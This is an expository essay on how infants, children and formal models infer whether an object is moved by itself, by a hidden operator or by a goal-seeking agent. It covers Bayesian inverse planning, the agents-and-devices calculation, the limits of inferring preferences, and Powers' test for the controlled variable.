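Older people make similar inferences, not always correctly. Saxe and her colleagues recount a newspaper story about a man in Manhattan who found a dead bird on his windowsill and exclaimed that somebody had thrown it at his window. They also mention a child who told researchers that the first river existed "because probably people always put water in a big hole". In 1928, the anthropologist Margaret Mead observed that Manus adults in the Admiralty Islands would usually mutter "a spirit" when a stone fell suddenly near them. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often people consider a hidden mover and reject the idea. But the man in Manhattan had presumably seen birds fly, so knowing that a thing can move itself doesn't always stop people from thinking that someone else moved it.

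### Boxes that start by themselves

An infant who can't see what made an object move can suppose that something else moved it or that it moved itself. Baillargeon, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Object Knowledge*, review experiments on how infants choose between these explanations. In one experiment by Woodward and colleagues, 7-month-olds saw a pillar on wheels, about as big as a person, roll behind a screen. A second pillar then rolled out from the other side. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if the first pillar stopped short of the second than if it ran into it. When a man and a woman replaced the pillars, contact made no difference to how long the infants looked. The infants had not seen what started the first pillar rolling, so they could have taken it to be self-propelled. Baillargeon and her colleagues conclude that infants assume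 a new object is inert until they get clear evidence that it isn't.

People and pillars differ in many ways, so Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, compared infants' reactions to the same box under two conditions. Some 5-month-olds saw a gloved hand hit the box, which then slid across the stage floor. Others saw the box start moving by itself while the hand lay still. In the test, the box reversed direction either after reaching a wall or in the open. Infants who had seen the hand hit the box looked longer when it reversed in the open than when it reversed at the wall, while those who had seen it start by itself looked for about the same time in both cases.

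Similarly, in other experiments, infants were surprised if the inert box stayed still when hit or stayed in mid-air when released, but they accepted both from the self-propelled box. But infants did not accept everything the self-propelled box did. Baillargeon and colleagues report that infants looked longer when it seemed to pass through a solid block than when it went under a table.

In one experiment with 6-month-olds, an experimenter raised a screen in front of a box, then lowered it to show that the box had gone. The experimenter's gloved hand stayed in view, so the infants could see that it hadn't taken the box away. When the box was self-propelled, the infants looked for less time if there was a second screen for it to hide behind than if there wasn't. The second screen made no difference when the box was inert. The infants seem to have supposed that the self-propelled box had moved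 behind the second screen.

In the experiment with 5-month-olds, the same motor drove the box in both conditions, and a person always started it. In one condition, the infants saw a hand hit the box, and the hand also hit a small switch beside it that started the motor. In the other, the experimenter pressed a button out of sight, so the box seemed to set off by itself. The infants credited this "self-propelled" box with its own source of energy, although it had a hidden operator, as the marionettes did.

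Infants can decide that an object is moving by its own energy, and that nobody is moving it, without deciding that it is acting towards a goal. Beier and Carey's silent condition suggested this, and *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration, not motion onset* lists several other experiments in which self-propulsion was not enough for infants to see an agent. *Mind the Gap* makes the same point about toddlers and a block that moved by itself. In an earlier study with a very similar set-up, toddlers who got hold of the block banged it about but never talked to it.

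### What is inside

People who think an object moves itself might expect to find something inside that makes it go. Setoh and colleagues (2013) tested this with 8-month-olds by turning puppets over to show that they were hollow. The infants looked longer at a hollow furry puppet than at a hollow one without fur if the puppets had moved by themselves, but fur made no difference if a person's hand had moved them both. The researchers concluded that infants expect an object to have something inside if it shows at least two signs of being an animate agent, such as fur and self-propelled motion.

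In *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022) showed sixteen 10-month-olds two puppets, one with fur and one with feathers. One slid back and forth by itself, and the other sat in a tray that a person held and moved in the same way. The infants then looked for 33.8 seconds when the self-moving puppet proved to be hollow and 23.3 seconds when the hand-moved one did.

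It seems the infants attributed the second puppet's motion to the hand and so had no reason to expect anything inside it. However, they had already tended to look longer at the self-moving puppet when the person picked it up and tilted it (34.3 seconds against 27.6), though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Some of the later difference may therefore reflect greater interest in that puppet, whether or not it was hollow.

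Infants do not treat every visible cause of motion like this. In a second experiment, another sixteen infants saw one puppet run into the other and stop, and the other then moved off. Adults have a strong impression that the first puppet makes the second one move. The infants looked for about the same time whichever puppet turned out to be hollow. In a third experiment, a plain box hit a furry one, and the infants looked longer when the furry one was hollow, as if the collision had not explained its motion. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that infants represent causes in more than one way, and that infants take a mover to explain an object's motion when it holds on to the object but not when it only hits it.

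This resembles the difference between a driver, who controls the car throughout, and a thrower, who lets go of the ball. But in these experiments a person held the object, while a puppet or a box hit it, so the type of mover changed along with the type of contact. The 5-month-olds in the study by Luo and her colleagues treated the box as inert after a single blow from a hand, and the infants in the beanbag experiments expected to find a hand that had already let go. Infants may be more willing to accept a hand as an explanation. They seem to learn about collisions later. Cicchino, Aslin and Rakison (2011) found that 14-month-olds, unlike 10-month-olds, were surprised when an object they had seen set in motion by a collision later moved by itself.

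The evidence from animals is limited and shaky. Mascalzoni and colleagues (2010) repeatedly showed newly hatched chicks one coloured object knocking another into motion, and made sure that both moved equally far. The chicks later spent more time with an object of the same colour as the one that had done the knocking, as though they took it for the better candidate for a mother. Wood and Wood (2019) tried to repeat the result but could not.

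Preschoolers can tell an experimenter what they think is inside a moving object. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021), in *There's something inside*, showed 92 four-year-olds videos of a self-moving puppet and a hand-moved one, and told them the objects came from alien planets. The children then chose between three "X-rays" of each puppet, showing animal-like insides, clockwork or nothing. Twenty children chose the empty X-ray for the self-moving puppet and 31 chose it for the hand-moved one, a difference that only just reached significance. The children who thought there was something inside had no clear preference between animal insides and clockwork. The 92 children did better with pictures of familiar things, and 45 of them chose animal insides for a sheep.

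The correct answer for a puppet is often a hand, but the children could not choose one. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz acknowledge that some children may have guessed that another agent was inside the object, making it move. Those children would have had to pick something else, which might explain why the answers were so evenly divided. The experiment shows that four-year-olds look for an inner cause when they can't see an outer one, but it does not show whether they ever suspect a hidden operator.

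### Mechanical claws

In all these experiments, the infants had to work out whether anyone was moving the object. Other researchers have shown infants who the operator is to see what difference it makes. Bertenthal and Boyer, in *Brief Familiarization Primes Covert Imitation in 9-month-old Infants*, summarise a study by Hofer, Hauf and Aschersleben (2005) in which infants watched a mechanical claw. The 12-month-olds saw the claw's actions as aimed at a goal. The 9-month-olds did so only after an experimenter had shown them how the claw worked.

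Bertenthal and Boyer ran their own claw experiments, based on a search mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. Infants of about 9 months who have found a toy several times in one place, A, often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another place, B. Longo and Bertenthal (2006) had found that 70 per cent of 9-month-olds made the same mistake when they had only watched an experimenter find the toy at A. They suggested that watching the search makes infants rehearse the action in their own motor system. If so, the mistake is a sign that an infant has matched the action it saw to one of its own.

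A pair of claws now hid the toy at A and retrieved it six times, while the operator stayed behind a curtain. The claws then hid the toy at B, and the infant could search. Thirty 9-month-olds took part in each of three versions.

- In the first version, infants went straight to the test, and 12 of the 30 searched at A.
- In the second, an experimenter first played with the claws and some toys in front of the infants for two minutes, and 14 of the 30 searched at A.
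- In the third, he spent the two minutes showing how the claws worked, by rolling toys away with them and fetching them back, and 20 of the 30 searched at A.

The infants had looked at the two hiding places in the same way in all three versions, so a difference in attention doesn't explain the results.

Bertenthal and Boyer think that the demonstration led infants to see the claws as a means to an end. In the second version the infants had also seen a person with the claws, but this hardly changed how they searched. This suggests that infants need to see what a person can do with a tool, not just that someone is holding it. The results don't establish this, however, because the third version differed significantly from the first but not from the second (*p* = 0.11).

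Experience may matter more than knowing about the operator. Bertenthal and Boyer also tested infants with a person reaching across the body, a movement that 9-month-olds seldom make themselves. Although the infants could see the person, most made the search error only after watching such reaches for two minutes. Familiarity with the movement could explain this result without the infants discovering an operator, and it might explain part of the claw result too.

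Three-month-olds can't yet grasp distant objects, but they can pick them up by swiping at them in "sticky" mittens. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) found that infants who practised with the mittens before the test saw another person's reaches in a mitten as goal-directed, while infants who practised only afterwards did not. Using a tool seems to be one way to learn that its movements serve somebody's goal.

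### A robot and its remote control

A remote control works from across the room, unlike a claw, which its operator has to hold. Infants are selective about what they think they can control from a distance. Carlson-Luden (1979) found that 10-month-olds readily learned that pushing a lever made a picture move, but resisted learning that it made a live person move, even though the timing was similar.

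Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, asked what children think of a robot once they have seen someone controlling it. Earlier experiments, such as those of Gelman and Gottfried (1996), had used a more obvious outside cause, such as a push. Somanader and his colleagues wanted a cause that children would have to infer. They tested 34 four-year-olds and 32 five-year-olds with a metal robot called Sparky, which had wheels, a head and eyes. The robot stood between a red ball and a green one. It turned towards one ball, drove up to it, hit it and backed away, then did the same with the other.

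About half the children saw the robot do this apparently by itself. The rest heard the experimenter explain that the red button on her remote control would make Sparky hit the red ball and the green button the green one. They then saw her press a button before each trip. All the children answered the same questions about what the robot could do and what it was like, and the researchers calculated the proportion of "yes" answers.

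| What the questions were about | Robot seemed to move by itself | Experimenter used the remote |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, thinking, remembering and counting | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Being alive, getting hungry, having a mother | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Being a machine, having wires, breaking and so on | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Within that row, it was clear for the questions about whether the robot could see the child and would remember the child. The remote control therefore made children more sceptical about some things, but it did not reliably change their answers about the robot's machinery or about whether it was alive, which they already doubted.

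The remote control was fake, and in both conditions a second experimenter drove the robot from the next room while watching through a two-way mirror. As a check, the researchers asked the children whether Sparky had moved by himself or something else had made him move. Of the 32 five-year-olds, 28 answered correctly, against 18 of the 34 four-year-olds. But for children who had not seen the remote, the "correct" answer was that Sparky had moved by himself, which was false. A four-year-old who answered otherwise because they suspected that someone was hiding next door would have been marked wrong. The four-year-olds' low score is still a concern, because it suggests that many of them had not understood the difference between the conditions. Somanader and colleagues adjusted for these answers in their main analysis.

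It is also unclear how much the children thought the buttons did. One press made the robot face the right ball, drive up to it and hit it. The experimenter chose the ball and the moment, but she did not appear to steer. A child could reasonably conclude that she had given the robot an order and that it still had to see the ball to reach it. Perhaps this is why the children who saw the remote still said "yes" to 40 per cent of the questions about seeing, thinking, remembering and counting, compared with 11 per cent for a television set. If the experimenter had steered the robot all the way to the ball with a joystick, it would have looked more like a driven car, and the figure might have been lower.

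### Why the operator's effect differs

Learning about an operator made 9-month-olds more likely to see a goal in the claw's movements, but it made preschoolers less likely to think that the robot could see and remember. These findings are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. A movement can be aimed at a toy whether the moving object guides itself or a person holds and guides it. When someone uses a claw to fetch a toy, the claw's movement serves a goal, just as the movement of her fingers does. This is indirect agency, and an infant who doesn't know about the person may have no reason to see a goal in the claw's movement.

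Seeing and remembering are different, because they are abilities of whatever guides the behaviour. For the robot to hit the ball, someone or something has to see the ball. Before the children knew about the remote control, the obvious candidate for this was the robot. Once they saw an experimenter choosing the ball, they could explain the robot's behaviour by what she saw and wanted, so they had less reason to believe that the robot could see. This didn't prove that the robot couldn't see, since a person can give orders to something that can.

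The claw also looks like a tool, which gives an infant little reason to think that it has a mind. The robot had eyes and a name, and the experimenter called it "he", so the preschoolers had more beliefs about its mind to give up. The studies also differed in the children's ages and in their measures, since the infants searched for a toy while the preschoolers answered questions. Somanader and his colleagues did not ask whether Sparky was trying to hit the ball. If this explanation is right, children who have seen the remote control should still say that the robot is going for the red ball, while doubting that it can see the ball.

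## How can the probability of agency be calculated from behaviour?

An observer who sees a car turn back from a closed street can calculate how probable each possible destination is, given a list of places the car might be going and an assumption about how a driver would get to each. A similar calculation can compare the whole list of goals with explanations that involve no goal, which gives a probability that an agent is involved.

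### Working backwards from actions to goals

*Inverse planning* means working backwards from actions to the goal that would explain them. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people do something like this when they watch someone move, and tested the idea with films of circles moving through mazes.

In their model, every step costs the circle something until it reaches its goal: 1 for a step along the grid and about 1.4 for a diagonal one. A perfect planner would always take the cheapest route. The model's planner usually does, but it sometimes takes a worse step, and a number called beta sets how often. This gives a probability for any sequence of steps, given a goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then reverses the direction:

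P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the circle has moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the final step is to divide each goal's result by the sum of the results for all the goals. Suppose a car is equally likely to be going to the airport or the stadium. It then takes a turn that 90 per cent of drivers going to the airport would take, but only 30 per cent of those going to the stadium would. The probability that it is going to the airport rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent.

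In the first experiment, 16 people watched a film of a circle moving through a maze with three marked goals. The film paused before the circle reached a goal, and they rated how likely each goal was. When a solid wall stood in the way, the circle had to go round it to reach either A or B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to B and the circle still went round, people took this as evidence against B and rated A nearly twice as likely.

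Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model, which allow different kinds of goal, with a simple rule based only on where the circle has just moved. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the observer assumes | Goal during the journey | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | -0.03 |
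| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the experiment in the last column, 23 people saw up to four routes and predicted which way the same circle would go from a new starting point. A single detour could be a mistake, but if the circle passes through the same out-of-the-way point from several starting places, it probably means to stop there. A goal that includes a stop fits such routes better, but it has a lower prior probability because there are so many possible places to stop.

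The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two columns because the two agree on most routes. It failed mainly when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier route was clear. No version did best at all three tasks, so the results support inverse planning in general more than any particular list of goals.

Later models relax some of the assumptions. The circles always knew the layout of the maze, but a driver may not know that a street is closed. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a model that infers beliefs and goals together, so driving into a closed street can count as a sensible plan based on an old map. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled agents that plan a little, act, and plan again, which allowed the researchers to infer goals from journeys that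 involved backtracking or ended in failure.

Considering every possible goal soon becomes impractical. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed for exact inference grows with the product of the number of goals, the planning effort at each step and the number of steps. Its model therefore uses the actions to suggest which goals to consider. For example, when someone spelling a word with blocks puts the *i* on the *n*, "pink" becomes a candidate.

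Baker and colleagues told their participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, so the participants only had to decide what an agent wanted. For the problem of deciding whether something is an agent, the researchers sketched a two-level model, which they were still developing. The upper level would choose between intentional, inanimate and merely animate motion, and the lower level would look for the best explanation of each kind.

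### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a calculation for deciding between two kinds of explanation, as a formal counterpart of Dennett's physical and intentional stances. The observer lists the devices that might be at work and gives each a weight according to how plausible it was beforehand. Each device gives some probability to the behaviour that actually occurred, and the weighted average of these probabilities is M_d. The observer does the same for a list of goal-seekers, which gives M_g. If an agent and a device seemed equally likely at the start, then

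P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a yellow triangle could move up, down, left or right. A device on this grid responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Six things can be in front of it and it has four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. The first time a situation comes up, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle moves left, the probability of "left" is 2/5 the next time that situation comes up. If it moves left again, the probability rises to 1/2, and it continues towards 1 if the triangle keeps making the same move. A triangle that always responds to a situation in the same way therefore soon becomes predictable as a device.

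A goal-seeker tries to reach one of the four balloons. It makes a best move towards its balloon most of the time and another move with probability ε (epsilon). The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages the probability of the observed moves over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves and has only one best move each time. If it always makes the best move, this average probability is 1/11. With one mistake it is 1/330, and with five it is about 1 in 670,000, so a few errors count against a goal without ruling it out.

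The table below gives the results as negative log likelihoods. Each value is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the path under an explanation, so a lower value means a better fit. A difference of 1 makes the explanation with the lower value about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | less than 1 in 100 million |
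| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| A roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

Guessing at random among the four moves would score 34.7 over 25 steps, so the goal-based explanation predicts the circling triangle's moves worse than random guessing does. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. Random guessing over 66 steps would score 91.5, so neither explanation predicts the route well, but the goal-based one does better.

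The random moves show a weakness of considering only two explanations. Guessing would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation, but the formula still divides all the probability between the two and gives 92 per cent to a device. That figure doesn't mean the observer has found a device that explains the moves.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, this is very poor planning, and the agent score is 92.14 against 64.49 for a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), which makes changes less likely as the journey goes on. The agent score fell to 30.30, making the agent a much better explanation than the device. Both calculations used the same path and differed only in what the observer assumed about agents.

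The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle did not plan any of these routes. The 99.9 per cent for the direct route is reasonable as the probability that something with a goal selected the moves, but not as the probability that the triangle had a goal. The calculation can also miss the experimenter, because someone who deliberately makes a triangle go round in circles has a goal other than reaching one of the four balloons.

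*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a method animators can use to choose a figure's movements so that a viewer who does inverse planning will infer, for instance, that the figure is helping another.

A system with a high P(agent) can still be a simple reactive mechanism. Orseau and colleagues mention a network from the Go program AlphaGo that plays at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. For the thermostat both descriptions are short, so Orseau and colleagues, like Dennett, treat it as borderline.

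### Ten turns on the way to the airport

To see how the evidence builds up, suppose a town has 50 equally likely destinations. A car passes ten junctions, each with three options, and always takes the best turn for the airport.

If the car turns at random, the probability of this route is (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. The probability is the same for a device that plays back a fixed list of turns, if we have no reason to expect one list over another. Only one of the 59,049 possible lists produces this route.

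A goal-seeker that takes a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time would make all ten turns correctly with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The observer did not know beforehand that the airport was the destination, so the observer must divide this by 50, which gives about 0.007. (Other destinations may share some of the turns, which would add a little.) The ratio of the probabilities of these turns under the two explanations is about 412 to 1, so P(agent) is 412/413, or about 99.8 per cent.

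Each correct turn multiplies the ratio by 2.7, but the first four only just make up for not knowing the destination, so P(agent) is still only about 52 per cent after them. Mistakes lower the ratio sharply. If the 10 per cent chance of error is split equally between the two wrong options, one wrong turn out of ten reduces the ratio to 23 and P(agent) to 96 per cent, and two wrong turns reduce P(agent) to 56 per cent.

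The observer must also decide on the list of destinations before seeing the route. Every route leads somewhere, and if each of the 59,049 possible routes counted as the best way to its own equally likely destination, a goal-seeker would be no more likely to take this route than something turning at random, so P(agent) would stay at 50 per cent.

Now suppose the car goes straight through ten crossroads. The rule "keep straight on", also with a 10 per cent error, gives this path a probability of 0.9^10. If the airport is the only one of the 50 destinations on that road, the goal-seeker explanation again gives the path a probability of 0.9^10 / 50. With no other device on the observer's list, P(agent) is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If all 50 destinations are further along the road, the two explanations are equally probable, at 50 per cent each. The straight path is not evidence of agency in either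 case, though a driver may be steering carefully the whole way.

None of these figures depends on who or what is steering. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that a person in the car is 19 times as likely to be choosing the turns as someone steering by radio. If both would drive to the airport in the same way, every turn is equally probable under either hypothesis, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 however many turns the observer sees. The 99.8 per cent is the probability that something with a goal is choosing the turns, whether it is in the car or elsewhere.

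The result depends on what the observer counts as an input. An observer who can see the steering wheel could use the rule "the car goes where the wheel points". If that rule is right 99 per cent of the time, it gives the ten turns a probability of about 0.9, and P(agent) for the car falls to about 0.8 per cent. The formula doesn't determine which of the two figures is right, because Orseau and colleagues assume somebody has already identified the system and its inputs.

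### Predicting the arrival but not the turns

The observer in this example knew the best route to each destination, but a stranger to the town would not. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will get to the airport.

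He contrasts this with a coin that starts heads up and turns over every minute. We can work out which face it will show in a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, and the same method gives the face at any minute in between. His prediction about the friend covers only the outcome. He can make it without knowing where in the city they start, but he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and plans well enough to get him there.

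But being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps is not enough to show agency. A comment in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* points out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but many tosses will come out close to half heads. Similarly, we can predict that a mountain will wear down without knowing much about its rocks. The comparison with devices explains the difference, because almost any long series of tosses ends up near half heads, with no need for a goal to explain it, whereas very few series of random turns end at an airport.

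Yudkowsky makes a comparison of this kind in another essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks the possible outcomes, for example by how soon the car reaches the airport, and measures how much better the friend does than a baseline in which the friend turns at random. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, objects in *Meaning and Agency* that this baseline is artificial, because the passenger doesn't believe the friend turns at random. To construct the baseline, she has to remove the friend's skill from her picture of the world and leave everything else in place, so she must already know which part of the picture is the agent.

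Demski's alternative uses the observer's actual beliefs. He says that Alice *endorses* Bob's belief about X if, on learning that Bob gives X a probability of *p*, she would adopt *p* as her own:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = *p*") = *p*

If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she should endorse his belief about it. Demski extends this to choices. Suppose Alice had a particular goal and learned what Bob chose. If she would then make the same choice, she sees Bob as pursuing that goal. The passenger meets this condition, because if she had to choose the next turn and knew that her friend would go left, she would go left too.

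This avoids the problem of the random driver, but it makes agency depend on the observer's ability. A taxi driver in the back seat might disagree with half of the friend's turns because he knows a faster way, even though the friend is obviously heading for the airport. Readers of Demski's essay raised the same problem about weak chess players and children. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuing their goals, and that an observer can judge from a more limited point of view, with less information or less time to think. The agents-and-devices calculation handles such cases more easily because it compares a clumsy driver with a device, not with the observer.

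Endorsement is no better at showing whether the agent is the friend or the car. The passenger would copy the direction whether she learned it from the friend's hands on the wheel or from the car's indicator.

### What the observer brings to the calculation

Orseau and colleagues describe P(agent) as a subjective probability, because it depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who initially gave an agent a 1 in 1,000 chance would put it at 29 per cent after the car's ten turns, rather than 99.8 per cent. More evidence can overcome this disagreement. After twenty correct turns, the same sceptic would be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

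More evidence can't resolve every disagreement about which explanations to consider. Suppose every junction has signs to all 50 destinations, and an observer's list of devices consists only of "follow the signs to the airport" and an equivalent rule for each of the other destinations. With the same error rate, these rules predict the turns exactly as well as the 50 goals do, so P(agent) stays at 50 per cent however far the car goes.

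One way to avoid choosing the list of devices by hand is to include every device that a computer program could describe, and to give shorter programs more weight. But Orseau and colleagues point out that one of these programs is a planner, and that any agent can be described as a device by adding a goal to the planner, which makes the description longer by only a fixed amount. That extra length limits how much more probable the goal-based description can be than the device description.

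They also suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against a device with a planner inside. But this penalty doesn't apply to the planning in goal-based descriptions, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty for complicated goals. These adjustments may be sensible, but they are based on a view about which things ought to count as agents, not on the behaviour.

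### Goals that behaviour cannot settle

A goal that fits everything a system has done so far may still give wrong predictions in a new situation. Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), by jbkjr, when discussing how AI systems would behave in situations nobody had yet observed. jbkjr replied that the goal-based model could be required to predict new situations too, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about what produces the behaviour. For example, a car that has always gone to the airport might be following a passenger's wishes or a memorised route, and it would behave differently in the two cases if a road closed.

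Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result, which holds even if the observer knows what the driver would do in every possible situation. They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

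The driver who goes to the airport could therefore be any of the following:

- someone who wants to get to the airport and plans well
- someone who dreads the airport and always chooses what is worst by their own standards
- someone who wants nothing and makes these turns regardless
- someone who values each turn for its own sake and doesn't care where the road leads

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify choosing the first, although most people would reject the others as needlessly strange. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards. Reversing both the planner and the rewards takes hardly any extra code, so the driver who dreads the airport is about as simple to describe as the one who wants to go there. The drivers who want nothing, or who value each turn, have close to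 the simplest possible descriptions, because one can construct these directly from the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic description of a person is probably longer, because it has to state the size of each bias. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since any description can be short in a contrived one.

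The result weakens inferences about the driver's goal more than it lowers P(agent). Suppose the observer of the ten turns also allows for drivers who dread a place and for drivers who always choose the worst option. Each of the 50 destinations now has four combinations of attitude and planner, or 200 in all. Two of them lead to the airport: wanting to go there and planning well, and dreading it and always choosing the worst option. The ratio halves to about 206, and P(agent) is still 99.5 per cent, but the observer has no reason to think that the driver wants to go to the airport rather than dreads it.

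The driver who wants nothing is harder to accommodate, because a system that makes fixed responses and has no goal is a device. Orseau and colleagues distinguish agents from devices by allowing only balloons as goals and by assuming that an agent usually makes good moves towards them. Baker and colleagues likewise assume a planner that tends to choose the more efficient route.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these *normative* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and observation cannot establish them. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. For example, a passenger who sees the driver miss the airport exit normally assumes that the driver missed it by mistake rather than on purpose.

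## How can a controller be told apart from the thing it controls?

If a driver in the car and someone steering by radio would take the same turns, watching the car gives no evidence about which of them is steering. An observer who can interfere with the car can learn more. She can push it sideways, ask the driver to let go of the wheel or alter the steering, and see what changes. Aristotle did something similar in a thought experiment when he removed pieces from his chain of movers.

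### Pushing the car to see what pushes back

William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour called perceptual control theory, used "control" narrowly to mean bringing a quantity to a chosen state and keeping it there by acting against whatever would change it. We can therefore test whether something is controlling a quantity by disturbing that quantity and seeing whether anything opposes the change. This is called the *test for the controlled variable*. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes it as a way to discover what a person is controlling.

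Powers (2007), in *PCT for the Beginner*, gives the example of a driver who keeps a car in the middle of its lane in a crosswind. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wind would push the car 2 metres to the right if nobody steered against it. Call this push *d*. The driver's steering shifts the car by some distance *o*, and the car ends up at a distance *p* from the middle of the lane:

p = d + o

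The driver steers against the error she sees, and the further the car is from the middle, the more she steers. If *G*, the *gain*, is the strength of her correction, then

o = -G × p

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = d / (1 + G). With a gain of 50, the car settles 2/51 of a metre from the middle, or about 4 centimetres, and her steering cancels the other 1.96 metres. If an observer expects the wind to move the car 2 metres and it moves only 4 centimetres, the observer has good evidence that something is holding the car in place.

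The observer can then ask the driver to take her hands off the wheel. If the car moves the full 2 metres, the driver was making the correction. If it still settles within a few centimetres of the middle, the driver was not needed, and the controller is most likely a lane-keeping computer in the car.

A gain of this size is realistic for a simple task. Powers (1978, *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*) asked practised people to hold a bar of light in place on a screen with a control stick, and estimated a gain of at least 30 in a typical case. A gain of 30 leaves about 3 per cent of each disturbance uncorrected, which for the car would be about 6 centimetres. *Crosswind Sensitivity of Passenger Cars* (1990) describes tests in which seven drivers drove vehicles with different set-ups past fans that blew from alternate sides. The aim was to find out which designs drivers preferred,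 but an observer could use the same track to look for a controller.

Some things oppose a push without controlling anything. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when someone nudges it. One way to rule out such cases is to stop the suspected controller from sensing the quantity it seems to control. If the driver shuts her eyes, the car will start to drift, whereas the marble rolls back without sensing anything.

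Taking the driver's hands off the wheel doesn't show that she is the controller either. The car would also move the full 2 metres if a mechanic disconnected the steering linkage, the rods and joints between the steering wheel and the front wheels. The correction depends on the linkage as much as on the driver. It also depends on her arms, and Richard Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* places even an organism's muscles outside the control system, in its environment.

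The driver, unlike the linkage, sets the position that the car returns to, which Powers calls the *reference*. If the observer asks her to drive half a metre left of the middle, the car will hold that new position against the same wind. Bending the linkage could make the car pull to the left, but the car would not then correct for the wind. Powers adds that nobody can set a person's reference directly. An experimenter has to stop and persuade the person to change it, whereas an artificial controller normally has a dial or some other input that lets the user set it.

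The test can also show that an observer has picked the wrong quantity. For example, an animal pressing a lever for food may be controlling its food supply, even if an observer assumes it is trying to press at a certain rate. Powers works out how it should then behave. Suppose it keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, so it presses 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute, the animal should press only 10 times a minute, and with 2 free pellets it should stop. If each pellet takes 20 presses instead, it should press twice as fast. According to Powers, researchers have observed that animals do change their pressing rate as predicted, which keeps their food supply the same.

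### What a spectator misses

Good control is hard to see, because the controlled quantity barely moves. Powers (1979) describes an experiment in *The Nature of Robots* that shows this difficulty. A person watches three cursors drifting from side to side on a screen, chooses one and tries to hold it still with a handle. The handle moves all three cursors, one in the opposite direction to the others. A computer also moves each cursor with a different slow disturbance that the person cannot see. A run lasts about a minute, and the computer records the handle's position 250 times.

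For the chosen cursor, the handle's position typically has a correlation of magnitude 0.995 with the hidden disturbance, but only about 0.1 with the cursor itself. The person could see only the cursor, so the disturbance could affect the hand only by moving the cursor. But a researcher who used these correlations to find the cause of the hand movements would pick the disturbance and dismiss the cursor as irrelevant.

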